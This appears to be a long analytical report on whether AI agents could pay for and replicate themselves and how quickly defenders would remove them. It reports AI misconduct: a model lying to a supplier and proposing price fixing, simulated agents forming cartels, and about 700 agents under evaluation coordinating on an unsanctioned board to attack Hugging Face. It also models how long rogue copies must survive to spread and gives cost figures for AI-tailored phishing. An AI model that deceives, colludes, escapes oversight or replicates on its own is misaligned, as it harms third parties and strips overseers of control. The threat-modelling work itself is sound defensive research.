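A harder version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists results for models from early 2026: $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $6,144 for GPT-5.4 and $5,634 for the open-weight GLM-5.1. Sonnet gained about $18 a day on its initial $500. The instructions price output at $100 per million tokens,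 and a run reportedly uses 60 to 100 million. At that rate, the tokens would cost $6,000 to $10,000, about as much as the agents ended with, so whether such a business is worth running depends largely on the price of tokens.

The simulation also supplies the customers. Their demand depends on price, season and weather, so an agent that stocks and prices its goods sensibly is sure to sell some. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of online shops and a supermarket, and a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents compete.

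Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, when competing, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote and was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. In another of the company's simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Price fixing can raise profits when there are only a few sellers, but not for long in a market that anyone can enter.

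Real customers were much harder for agents to deal with. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, according to The Decoder. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", whose net worth dropped from about $1,000 to less than $800, largely because it gave discounts too freely and sold goods below cost.

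Agents at other companies did no better. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in offices, with total sales of more than $14,000. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs blamed the agents' poor long-term planning and judgement, and their habit of putting customers' wishes before profit.

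Claudius did much better in the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, could see what each item had cost, and was instructed to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Because the model and the tools changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed, but Anthropic counts the required checks among the most useful changes.

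Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which set sales targets and had the power to approve or reject Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the second agent's management.

These profits don't show that Claudius could have supported itself. People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued it from bad deals. In one case, a staff member pointed out that an onion contract Claudius was about to make would break a 1958 law. Anthropic doesn't say how much the models or this help cost. If the help took half an hour a day at $30 an hour, it alone would cost $15 a day.

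Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In 2026 it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff but placed large, unnecessary orders. An early report from the Retail Owners Institute put the shop's revenue at $2,000. At $20 an hour, its two full-time workers would cost $1,600 a week before rent. Andon Labs employs these workers itself and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

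Andon Labs' four online radio stations needed no shop staff, but they earned little. Each started with $20, according to RAIN News' *Four AI radio stations demonstrate potential and peril*, and had to buy music and find advertisers. In about six months, the stations together took in a few hundred dollars, including a single $45 sponsorship (Barrett Media, 2026). That is less than a dollar a day per station. Barrett Media asks whether the cause was the models or Andon Labs' instructions. Another possible cause is that few advertisers want to sponsor an unknown station.

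### Paying without a bank account

In all these businesses, a company could hold the bank account and sign the contracts. An agent without an owner can use a cryptocurrency wallet instead.

The agent can then pay other programs through a system called x402. When it requests something that costs money, the server replies with a price and the web's rarely used status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent's wallet sends the money, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency whose value is tied to the dollar), and the server delivers. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that people never adopted very small payments because deciding whether each web page is worth a few cents is tiring. An agent can make these decisions much faster.

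Computing power can be bought without an identity check on decentralised processor markets, where people rent out spare machines for cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues consider these markets promising for running models when nobody needs an instant answer, because running a model takes far fewer processors working together than training one. But they found no systematic comparison with ordinary cloud companies, and they warn that a low hourly price doesn't guarantee a low price per token. A harness replicator can buy a model's output instead of renting a processor to run the model. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) points out that Venice.ai sells the output of open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without requiring an account.

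Some of these markets offer trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. An agent can keep the key to its wallet there, so neither its developer nor its host can take the money. But the host can still switch off the machine, and the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze any that the agent holds.

These services make it much easier for an agent to spend money than to earn it. A wallet does little to reduce the identity handicap, because it doesn't reassure clients or marketplaces.

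### Agents that have to earn or stop

Conway Research's Automaton (2026) is a free template for an agent that must pay its own running costs. When someone starts one, it creates a wallet and receives an initial instruction. It then works in a loop while a separate program regularly checks its balance. As the money runs down, the agent switches to a cheaper model, checks for work less often and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. Bankless notes that none of the components is new and that Conway's contribution was to combine them around the rule that an agent must pay to keep running. The project's stated aims include replication. Its code had 4,524 GitHub stars (bookmarks from interested users) when SourcePulse described it in *automaton by Conway-Research*.

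The rule gives an agent more time but no income. An agent with $90 lasts three days if it spends $30 a day and a month if it spends $3 a day, but the cheaper model may be worse at finding work. Anyone can also top up the wallet, so an Automaton that keeps running isn't necessarily earning anything.

There seem to be no public figures on how many Automatons have covered their costs or how many descendants they have had. *Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), a post written in the voice of an agent on Conway's cloud service, says the agent ran for more than 230 hours while paying for its own computing. That is less than ten days, and a starting balance could have covered the cost. Autonomys describes a similar "Funding Agent" that renews its computing power automatically, but with contributions from users.

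The clearest accounts are about an agent called Sami. A Japanese team reportedly gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions, and only Sami survived. According to its blog, samiopenlife, Sami had spent $2,370 in 79 days and earned $50, or about 2% of its costs. Even if all of the original $600 went on those costs, someone must have added at least $1,720. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* presents Sami as a success. Sami may have found more income later, but in those 79 days its backers' money covered almost all of its costs.

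Sami tried five ways to earn, and all of them failed within 40 days. One publishing platform suspended its account without giving a reason, and another limited how often it could post. One online job market for agents rejected every bid Sami made, and it got no work from a second. So an agent without an owner has trouble reaching customers as well as persuading them to buy. Deskloom, an online shop run by Claude, did put digital products up for sale, but its public log showed no sales and about $72 left of its original $100.

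*Non-Coder Gives OpenClaw Agent $100* (2026) describes a possible counterexample, an agent called Ron that set up a paid online community bringing in $8,374 a month after 13 days. If the figure is right, an agent can choose and design a business that people will pay for. But Ron had a human partner, Robbie Houston, who clicked the buttons it told him to. Houston could open accounts and deal with anyone who wanted to know who was behind the business, help that Sami lacked. After 13 days, no monthly subscriber had yet had to decide whether to renew.

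### Living on the price of a token

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to breed agents that pay for themselves. Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched it in December 2024, and Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*, using blockchain records, thousands of social media posts and interviews with the developers. Each agent launched its own "meme coin", a cryptocurrency token with no purpose beyond trading and amusement, and promoted it on X. The agent's holdings were meant to pay for its computing power. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, it could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If it missed that target within a set period, such as 14 days, it was supposed to shut itself down.

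The original agent had 13 descendants: two children, six grandchildren, four great-grandchildren and one great-great-grandchild. The children averaged three offspring each, but the grandchildren averaged 0.67 and the great-grandchildren 0.25, below the one offspring per agent needed to maintain their numbers. By May 2025 all the descendants were gone, while the original was still running with $114,072 in its wallet.

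That is the largest sum in any of these trials. At Sami's $30 a day, it would last for more than ten years if the agent could sell its holdings at the price Hu and Rong used, but a large sale can push down a token's price. A token's total value is an even worse guide to income, because it is the price in the latest trade multiplied by the number of tokens. If someone pays $500 for a thousandth of the tokens, the total value is $500,000, but the agent receives at most $500 from that trade, and nothing if the seller was another trader.

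An agent can pay its bills with speculators' money as well as with customers' money, but speculators' money is hard to keep raising. Most people who buy a meme coin hope to sell it to someone else for more, so the income lasts only as long as new buyers keep arriving. Each descendant also had to attract buyers to another new token. Hu and Rong found that waves of public excitement could matter more to an agent's early prospects than anything in its design.

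The agents also faced competitors already in the niche. Traders known as snipers, many of them automated, watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought the first tokens before ordinary buyers could, which wiped out an early generation of agents. The developers responded by having the agents spread money over seven possible launches, and later by having them abandon any launch that looked suspicious. Hu and Rong call these interventions crucial to the survival of later generations, so the population depended on unpaid human help as well as on speculators.

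Spore.fun's developers had a switch that could shut down any of its agents, and X could have cut an agent off from the audience for its token by suspending its account. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* therefore overstates the case when it cites Spore.fun as an example of agents that no human can stop.

Gifts can be as large as trading gains. The investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Terminal of Truths, an AI account on X that began as performance art. Hu and Rong report that a meme coin associated with it later peaked at a value of $1 billion. A population of replicators could hardly count on such fame, since a thousand copies of a famous account would not attract a thousand such gifts. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) still places self-funding agents of this kind in one of its categories of blockchain agents with the fewest members.

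### The warning about unstoppable agents

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also contains a prominent warning about these agents. Members and collaborators of the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group that includes Cornell Tech and several other universities, wrote the survey. They released it in June 2026, and more than two dozen researchers took part, according to the University of Bern (2026). An earlier paper, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), argued that such access creates new ways for AI to cause harm.

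Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone could launch one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service could escape its restrictions and copy itself. They argue that the necessary abilities are improving quickly, citing METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months. Such an agent could do harm by attacking software or by pursuing a slightly wrong goal it had learned in training. It might also gather resources and protect itself, because both are useful for almost any goal.

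Cryptocurrency makes these dangers harder to control. A bank or online platform can suspend an account or reverse a fraudulent payment, but no one has that power over a blockchain. Regulation mostly applies to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, so an agent that keeps its own key and pays other agents directly may never deal with a regulated business. If no person directs the agent's payments, it is also unclear whom the law should hold responsible. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps and automatic suspension when an agent behaves oddly, but they leave open how anyone would shut down an agent on machines that no single party controls.

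The same survey rejects the popular idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet automates payments, but it doesn't make the agent more intelligent or harder to switch off. This is compatible with the warning, which is about what could happen once capable agents also have computing power that nobody can withdraw.

Allen and colleagues also wrote that copying onto outside machines "remains out of reach", citing RepliBench's results from 2025. Agents had already done this in Palisade's experiments in May 2026, although only on deliberately vulnerable servers. A larger gap in the argument is that the survey shows how an agent could hold and spend money but gives no example of one that earns enough to keep running.

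### Weak ability or weak demand?

The table separates the sources of money in the attempts that come closest to self-support.

| Attempt | From customers | From backers | From a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | Mostly profitable weeks | Staff labour; model costs not stated | None |
| Four radio stations | A few hundred dollars in six months | $20 each to start | None |
| Sami | $50 in 79 days | At least $2,320 | None |
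| Ron | $8,374 a month, reported after 13 days | $100 and a partner's work | None |
| Spore.fun's original agent | None reported | Developers' repairs | Most or all of its $114,072 |

None of these cases shows an agent covering its full costs without a subsidy. Claudius made a profit but relied on people to do physical work and rescue it. Ron relied on a partner, and Spore.fun's original agent relied on speculation and its developers' repairs.

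The best explanation for the early losses is that the agents weren't capable enough. One agent sold $50,000 of credit for $1,000, which a shortage of customers doesn't explain, and better models, tools and procedures eliminated most of Claudius's losses. Stronger models will probably make such mistakes even rarer. Pressure to earn seems to matter less. A demanding boss did little to help Claudius, and the threat of being switched off doesn't bring an Automaton new customers.

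For agents that work purely online, demand and access look like the bigger problems. Deskloom had products but no buyers, and Sami lost its accounts or its bids before it could build a business. A more capable agent might win more bids, but its competitors could use the same model. Spore.fun was also poorly designed, because it rewarded agents for a high token price, which can collapse overnight, rather than for steady income.

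The ten known failures, six agents in the Japanese trial and four radio stations, are too few to show that agents can't live on their own earnings. If one launch in four succeeded, ten in a row would still fail about 6% of the time. Some successes may also have gone unreported, since anyone with a profitable agent has a reason not to attract imitators. But a single success would not be enough for a replicator, because a second copy would need its own customers. Ron's subscribers would have little reason to pay for a second community just like the first.

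## How quickly would defenders remove a new population?

An agent that finds a machine to take over, or work that covers its operating costs, must still survive long enough to make more copies. How long it survives depends heavily on defender crowding, meaning how many parties guard a resource against newcomers and how fast they act. Defender crowding can be measured as the share of copies those parties remove each day.

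When defenders act independently, the shares of copies they remove each day roughly add up. Suppose device owners remove 10% of an agent's copies a day, hosting companies 5% and internet providers 2%. The copies then last about six days on average (1 ÷ 0.17), compared with ten days if only device owners acted. If a payment company removes another 7% a day by freezing accounts, the average falls to just over four days.

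### Who does the removing

| Defender | What it guards | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Device owners | Household devices, office computers, servers | Restart, wipe or unplug one machine |
| Software vendors | Every machine that installs their updates | Close a way in on millions of machines |
| Internet and hosting providers | Their customers' connections and servers | Filter traffic or disconnect infected machines |
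| Cloud companies and model providers | Rented processors and access to commercial models | Close an account, with every copy that uses it |
| Banks, marketplaces and stablecoin issuers | Money | Freeze the funds of copies that share an account |
| Police | Nothing directly | Seize control servers and arrest operators |
| AI systems that search for flaws | Software that attackers have not yet broken into | Find a way in before attackers do |

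Commercial models and data-centre processors are the most closely watched resources, because a provider, a paying customer and often a bank all have a reason to check unusual use. A cheap TV box may have only its owner to notice a problem, and the owner rarely thinks of it as a computer.

Patching a vulnerability doesn't necessarily remove an intruder who has already used it. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* points out that, after an attack on WordPress sites in July 2026, updates did not fix sites that attackers had already entered. A patch mainly limits how many new copies an agent can make, and defenders still have to find the existing ones.

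### The epidemic threshold

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, researchers at IBM, adapted the mathematics of infectious disease to computer viruses. In the simplest version of their model, i is the share of vulnerable machines that a virus occupies, b is the number of new infections per infected machine per day when nearly all the others are free, and m is the removal rate. Cleaned machines can catch the virus again. Then

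di/dt = bi(1 − i) − mi

While the infected share of machines, i, is small, the virus population grows at the rate b − m, where b is the rate at which copies are made and m is the rate at which they are lost. The virus spreads only if b is larger than m, and it then levels off at a share 1 − m/b of the machines. Kephart and White concluded that an imperfect defence can still be highly effective, because it only has to ensure that copies are lost faster than they are made.

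Anthropic's researchers estimate that a population on household devices would double within days, so three days is a reasonable figure to try. A population that doubles every three days without removals grows at a rate of ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 per day. It dies out if defenders remove copies after an average of less than 1 ÷ 0.23, or about 4.3 days.

| Average life of a copy | Net growth per day | 1,000 copies after 30 days, if targets are plentiful | Share of vulnerable machines held in the long run |
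|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | −10% | 47 | 0% |
| 4 days | −2% | 570 | 0% |
| 5 days | 3% | 2,500 | 13% |
| 10 days | 13% | 51,000 | 57% |
| 30 days | 20% | 377,000 | 86% |

An extra day of life makes a much larger difference near the threshold than far above it. For any other speed of copying, the critical lifetime is 1.44 times the doubling time. At the upper limit that Palisade calculated for GPU servers, a doubling every 53 minutes, defenders would have to remove the average copy within 76 minutes.

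The threshold depends on the average lifetime, which can differ greatly from the typical lifetime. If defenders remove nine copies in ten after a day but the tenth lasts 60 days, the average is 6.9 days and the population grows. A few neglected machines can therefore sustain a population even when most defenders remove copies quickly. A company that studied its own well-run network could easily miss this, because almost every copy there would disappear overnight.

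Early computer viruses mostly failed to spread. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) analysed incidents in a large group of PCs and found that only a small fraction of known viruses had caused a real incident, partly because many didn't spread fast enough to outpace their removal. Surprisingly few machines in well-protected businesses were infected, which Kephart and White attributed to staff checking the surrounding machines when they found an infected one.

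The same practice would work well against agents whose copies resemble one another. If copies last ten days on average, and each one that defenders find immediately leads them to two more, the average lifetime falls to about 3.3 days and the population shrinks. This works inside a company or a cloud provider, where one team can search every machine, but does little across a million unrelated households.

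Dividing a network also helps. On a network of 100 machines that can all reach one another, each infected machine has 99 possible targets. In ten closed groups of ten, it has nine. If the virus attacks every machine it can reach at the same rate, defenders of the divided network can stop it by removing copies one-eleventh as fast as they would need to on the undivided one. The benefit is smaller against an agent that needs hours for each capture, because the capture time limits its spread until it runs out of targets in its group.

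### How long known flaws stay open

WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, released a fix on July 17, 2026 for a flaw that let strangers take over a site without a password. Attacks began within 90 minutes, according to UT Austin RSOC. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that researchers began using the fix to identify the flaw, and that working attack code was circulating within two days. The security company Patchstack blocked more than 65,000 attempts in the days after the announcement, all of them against sites that still lacked the fix.

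WordPress forced many sites to update, but Falcon Internet's *wp2shell* (2026) estimates that one in five affected sites still had not installed the fix by late August. That is a rough figure from a hosting company's blog, but even if the true share was one in twenty, many sites would still have been vulnerable five weeks after the flaw was disclosed.

Household devices stay vulnerable longer. Synthient disclosed the weakness behind the Kimwolf botnet on January 2, 2026. Eleven weeks later, on March 19, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the disclosure had slowed the botnet somewhat, but that several others had copied its method and were competing for the remaining vulnerable devices.

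These figures describe how long a way in stays open. The best available figure for how long an intruder stays is the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which Palisade cites as ten days. That is more than twice the critical lifetime for a population that doubles every three days. The average is probably longer than the median, since some intrusions last for months. However, an agent that kept a GPU busy around the clock would be easier to spot than most intruders.

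### The PHP emergency

The fastest large defence of 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. On October 21, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in.

The defence started slowly. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, found one of the flaws in 2024, but work on it stalled for months. At the time, researchers didn't think anyone could exploit it, but AI changed that. The foundation got PHP included in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for securing widely used software, and the security firm Calif began an audit. Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working attack, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026).

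The foundation and its partners then spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before telling the public, but the secret leaked a day early. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17, and it recorded several more from apparently separate attackers in the hours before the release, according to statements collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Most of the preparation still worked. The hosting company DreamHost reported that it had updated its whole network, and Deniz (2026) describes in *php2shell* how his team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours, largely because it already had a list of which server ran which version.

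The mass break-ins that many experts expected didn't happen. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the early distribution of fixes, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. On a busy server, other visitors' requests tended to spoil the attack. Quiet servers were less safe, and someone broke into an unpatched one baited with $2,000 in bitcoin after about 19 hours. The PHP case is good evidence that a few large companies can protect much of the web within days, but weaker evidence that they would have stopped attackers who had an easier flaw to exploit.

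It also missed many machines. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* reports that PHP 8.1 and older versions receive no official fixed release. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria notes that PHP also runs in twelve-year-old home routers and in storage devices, though he considers them low risk unless they are reachable from untrusted networks. In November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). A harness replicator needs only a small server, so it could run on machines that never receive these updates.

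### What takedowns leave behind

The Conficker worm is the classic example of an infection that persisted after defenders disrupted it. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw it used, and infected millions of computers. A coalition of companies took over the internet addresses that the worm contacted for instructions, and its creators eventually abandoned it. Yet nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, according to a 2015 study by Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten, which found no visible effect from national clean-up campaigns.

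If Conficker fell from a peak of roughly six million machines to one million in five and a half years, it lost about 0.09% of its machines a day, and the average infection lasted about three years. An active population of agents would probably meet a stronger response, because internet providers may have decided that a worm no one controlled wasn't worth removing. But Conficker's slow decline shows that the owners of those computers did little on their own.

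Cutting off Conficker's control servers made it harmless because each infected machine depended on outside instructions. Cutting off outside servers would not have the same effect on a weight-based replicator, which carries the model that makes its decisions. For a harness replicator, the model provider plays roughly the role of the control server, and if the provider blocks the agent, only idle files remain.

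Police were more thorough with Emotet, a botnet that spread by email and installed other criminals' programs for a fee. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers, and that April they used its own update system to delete it from infected computers. It came back in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on computers TrickBot already controlled. Police had removed almost all the copies, but some people still had the code and wanted to use it.

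Even a large clean-up only delays the population's recovery if some copies survive and conditions stay the same. Suppose the population would double every three days without losses, but each copy lasts ten days on average. If police removed 99% of the copies once, the population would return to its old size in 35 days. To eliminate it, defenders would have to find every copy, repeat the operation every month or so, or make a change that permanently slows its growth.

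The action against Aisuru and Kimwolf took longer than that. Kimwolf began spreading in October 2025, and authorities seized the infrastructure of four botnets in March 2026, after the botnets had hijacked three million devices and launched more than 300,000 attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. Police arrested the alleged operator two months later, although KrebsOnSecurity had named him in February. A population that started with one copy and doubled every three days would pass two million in 63 days if nobody removed any copies, so police who need five months to act can't stop such a spread in its early stages.

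Police are least useful against a population of agents that has no operator to arrest. But such a population would also have nobody to rebuild it after a takedown, so it would have to recover from whichever copies survived. By contrast, Kimwolf's operators restored their botnet within days of an earlier takedown because they were safely outside it and knew a way back in.

### A thousand agents on one company's models

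The largest known group of misbehaving agents was much easier to switch off than a botnet. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

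OpenAI hosted the models that all of these agents used, so it could stop every agent by ending the evaluation, and METR could afterwards study how they had reasoned and cooperated. Copies that rent a commercial model would be in a similar position once the provider had linked them to one another. But a provider has to notice the agents in time to stop them. OpenAI had set these agents to work on hacking, in conditions it had designed, and hundreds still joined the attack. A provider would have less reason to watch a customer whose agents seemed to be writing reports.

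### Does AI help defenders more than newcomers?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI helped Calif show that PHP's old flaws were dangerous, and the developers fixed them before most attackers had a working method. A defender who repairs a flaw in shared software protects everyone who installs the update, while an attacker has to break into each machine separately. But AI also helps attackers. Four days after the PHP release, researchers at the security firm Dream found traces of what appeared to be an AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, according to Tsai.

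AI may also overload the people who repair software. According to the PHP Foundation, which Whittaker cites, reports of flaws keep increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. That makes repair the bottleneck, and an attacker's AI could find and exploit a reported flaw before anyone fixes it.

Attackers, however, have little left to gain from speed. Suppose owners install a fix at a steady rate that leaves one in five sites vulnerable after five weeks, as in the WordPress estimate. An attacker who needs ten days to turn the fix into a working attack finds 63% of the sites still vulnerable, compared with 96% for one who needs a day. Going from a day to 90 minutes adds only about four percentage points. Defenders have far more to gain, because most of the targets would be gone if owners installed fixes within days instead of weeks.

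How quickly defenders would remove a new population depends on who maintains the machines it runs on. A web host can let software test and install an update on thousands of sites overnight. Finding flaws in a TV box does not help defenders if its manufacturer issues no updates. AI is therefore likely to favour defenders on maintained machines and new populations on unmaintained ones. Unmaintained machines will probably become easier to enter, since new flaws keep turning up in old software.

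This assessment covers how intruders get into systems. There is much less evidence on whether AI helps defenders find intruders already inside more quickly, which matters more for the removal rate.

### If ordinary defences failed

*Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that RAND, an American research institute, ran about a population of agents that had already spread around the world. Participants advised the US president on the government's response to a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, set about a week later. A population that doubles every three days grows fivefold in that time.

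*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a separate RAND study, examines three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. It assumes an AI that is spreading globally, poses an imminent catastrophic threat and can survive without people to maintain its hardware. Such an AI would be far more dangerous than a few thousand agents trying to pay for servers. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would suit a smaller population better.

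The most drastic measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the electricity grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

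Shutting down the internet would hinder copying, but the network has no central switch. The US government might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of its central servers. But stored copies of these addresses would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting cables and disabling exchange points would slow traffic without stopping it. Vermeer stresses that even a successful shutdown would only contain the agents, and that people would then have to remove them without the internet.

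Vermeer's third option is to release AI tools against the agents. One version, "digital vermin", would be programs that compete with the agents by copying themselves onto the same machines and using up the computing power there. They would have to break into machines and adapt faster than the agents could delete them, and ideally they would contain a switch to turn them off afterwards. He objects that a capable AI might wipe them out, or find the switch and use it.

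The break-even rule suggests two further problems. First, to starve an agent that needs 2.5 free machines per thousand, the vermin would have to keep the free number below 2.5 by filling nearly every vulnerable machine, including those that no agent had reached. Their owners would then suffer much of the damage the vermin were meant to prevent. Something like this happened in 2003, when Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm, flooded networks with its own traffic. Second, a harness replicator uses so little processing power that the vermin would have to slow a machine almost to a standstill to stop the replicator from running. Vermin would make more sense against weight-based replicators, because far fewer machines can run a model and the vermin would have to fill only those.

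The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for the agents and delete them. It would raise the removal rate without having to fill machines that no agent had reached, and Vermeer notes that it could draw on whole data centres while the agents had to find processors where they could. If the agents ran on two million TV boxes, a government could match their combined computing power by renting about 40 data-centre chips. But a hunter independent enough to beat the agents might also escape its makers' control, and restrictions that prevented this might make it too weak to win. Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than the other two options but still highly speculative, and concludes that governments should plan joint responses before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one.

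## Could AI agents live where human criminals and businesses cannot?

Criminals and businesses pass up some opportunities because a person's time would cost more than the opportunity pays. It isn't worth spending an hour to defraud someone of 50 cents or to do a job that pays a dollar. An AI agent can do such work for the price of its tokens, so these opportunities are the best candidates for unexploited niches. The main objection is that people can buy the same tokens and use AI to pursue these opportunities themselves.

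### Why attackers seldom work on one victim at a time

Most internet users escape serious harm even though many of them neglect basic security. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explained this by comparing two attackers. One sends the same message to everybody, at a cost that hardly depends on the number of recipients. The other works on each victim separately, so reaching twice as many people costs her twice as much. For both of them,

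income = N × Y × V

where N is the number of people reached, Y is the share who fall for the attack and V is the average amount taken from each victim.

Herley's example of a bulk attack was the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam, rounded to 350 million messages and $2,800 in sales. He assumed that it broke even, so it also cost $2,800. If a targeted attacker spends an hour on each person at the minimum wage, she can attack only 386 people for that money. The bulk attacker reaches about 900,000 times as many, so the targeted attacker's average income per person attacked (Y × V) must be about 900,000 times as high for her to earn the same.

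Better response rates can't close a gap of that size. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing message and 72% for a tailored one, which is only 4.5 times as many. The targeted attacker therefore has to find rich victims whose wealth she can see from outside. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so she ignores nearly everyone.

Herley also worked out when the bulk attacker should tailor his messages. Each message earns $0.000008. If tailoring makes a message 4.5 times as likely to succeed, it earns an extra $0.000028. Tailoring is therefore profitable only if it costs less than that per message, and only a fully automatic method could cost so little.

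### The same comparison at token prices

Language models can tailor messages automatically, though not quite that cheaply. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of writing one tailored email at $0.002 to $0.004, using models that are now old. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a test in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated system, compared with 12% for generic messages. Human experts did about as well as the system. The ratio of 54 to 12 happens to be 4.5 again, so the table uses that improvement for both kinds of tailoring and a model price of $0.003 per email.

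| | Same message to everyone | Tailored by hand | Tailored by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $0.000008 | $7.25 | $0.003 |
| People reached for $2,800 | 350 million | 386 | 933,000 |
| Expected number of victims | 28 | 0.00014 | 0.34 |
| Loss per victim needed to break even | $100 | $20 million | $8,300 |

If each victim loses $100, using a model to tailor emails would bring in about $34 for every $2,800 spent, so it would still be far less profitable than bulk spam. Tailoring could be profitable in a fraud that takes more than $8,300 from each victim, but a fraud of that size usually requires much more work than one email.

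The figures for tailored messages are rough. The 4.5-fold improvement comes from tests that measured clicks, not sales, and in which even generic messages did well. An hour of skilled work might also improve results by much more than that, in which case the table understates the return on human effort. The fall in cost is more certain. An attacker who could make less than $7.25 from a person, on average, would have lost money by spending an hour of human labor on them, but may now profit by spending 0.3 cents on a model.

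Cheap attempts should help attackers most where viable victims are rare. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) showed that attackers waste effort on people who yield nothing, so when few people are viable victims, attackers can profitably attack far fewer of them. An attacker can afford many more failures when each attempt costs 0.3 cents than when each takes an hour of work.

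### Small targets

The argument also applies to software. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack as

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and building the attack

A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. Attackers therefore concentrate on popular software, as do the researchers who look for flaws to fix. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make the neglected programs profitable to attack.

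Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 54 as possibly vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270 in tokens, or $90 per serious flaw, which they considered too much for programs with so few users. Because the model made mistakes, people also had to check its reports. At half an hour per report and $30 an hour, checking all 54 would cost $810, three times as much as the search.

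Both costs have since fallen. Newer models can do much of the checking themselves, and if prices have fallen thirteenfold a year, as Epoch AI reports, the $270 search would now cost about $5. The extensions are also lightly defended. Only one developer replied when the researchers reported the flaws. But nobody has shown that breaking into them earns money, and an extension with 500 users may have nothing worth stealing.

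Small organisations are in a similar position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that cheaper attacks make viable targets of many organisations that were not previously worth an attacker's time. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) puts the token cost of running a prototype that extorts its victims automatically at about $0.70 per run. That works out at $30 per million tokens, which is a high price, so the true token cost may be lower, but the figure excludes the cost of getting into the victim's computer and collecting the money.

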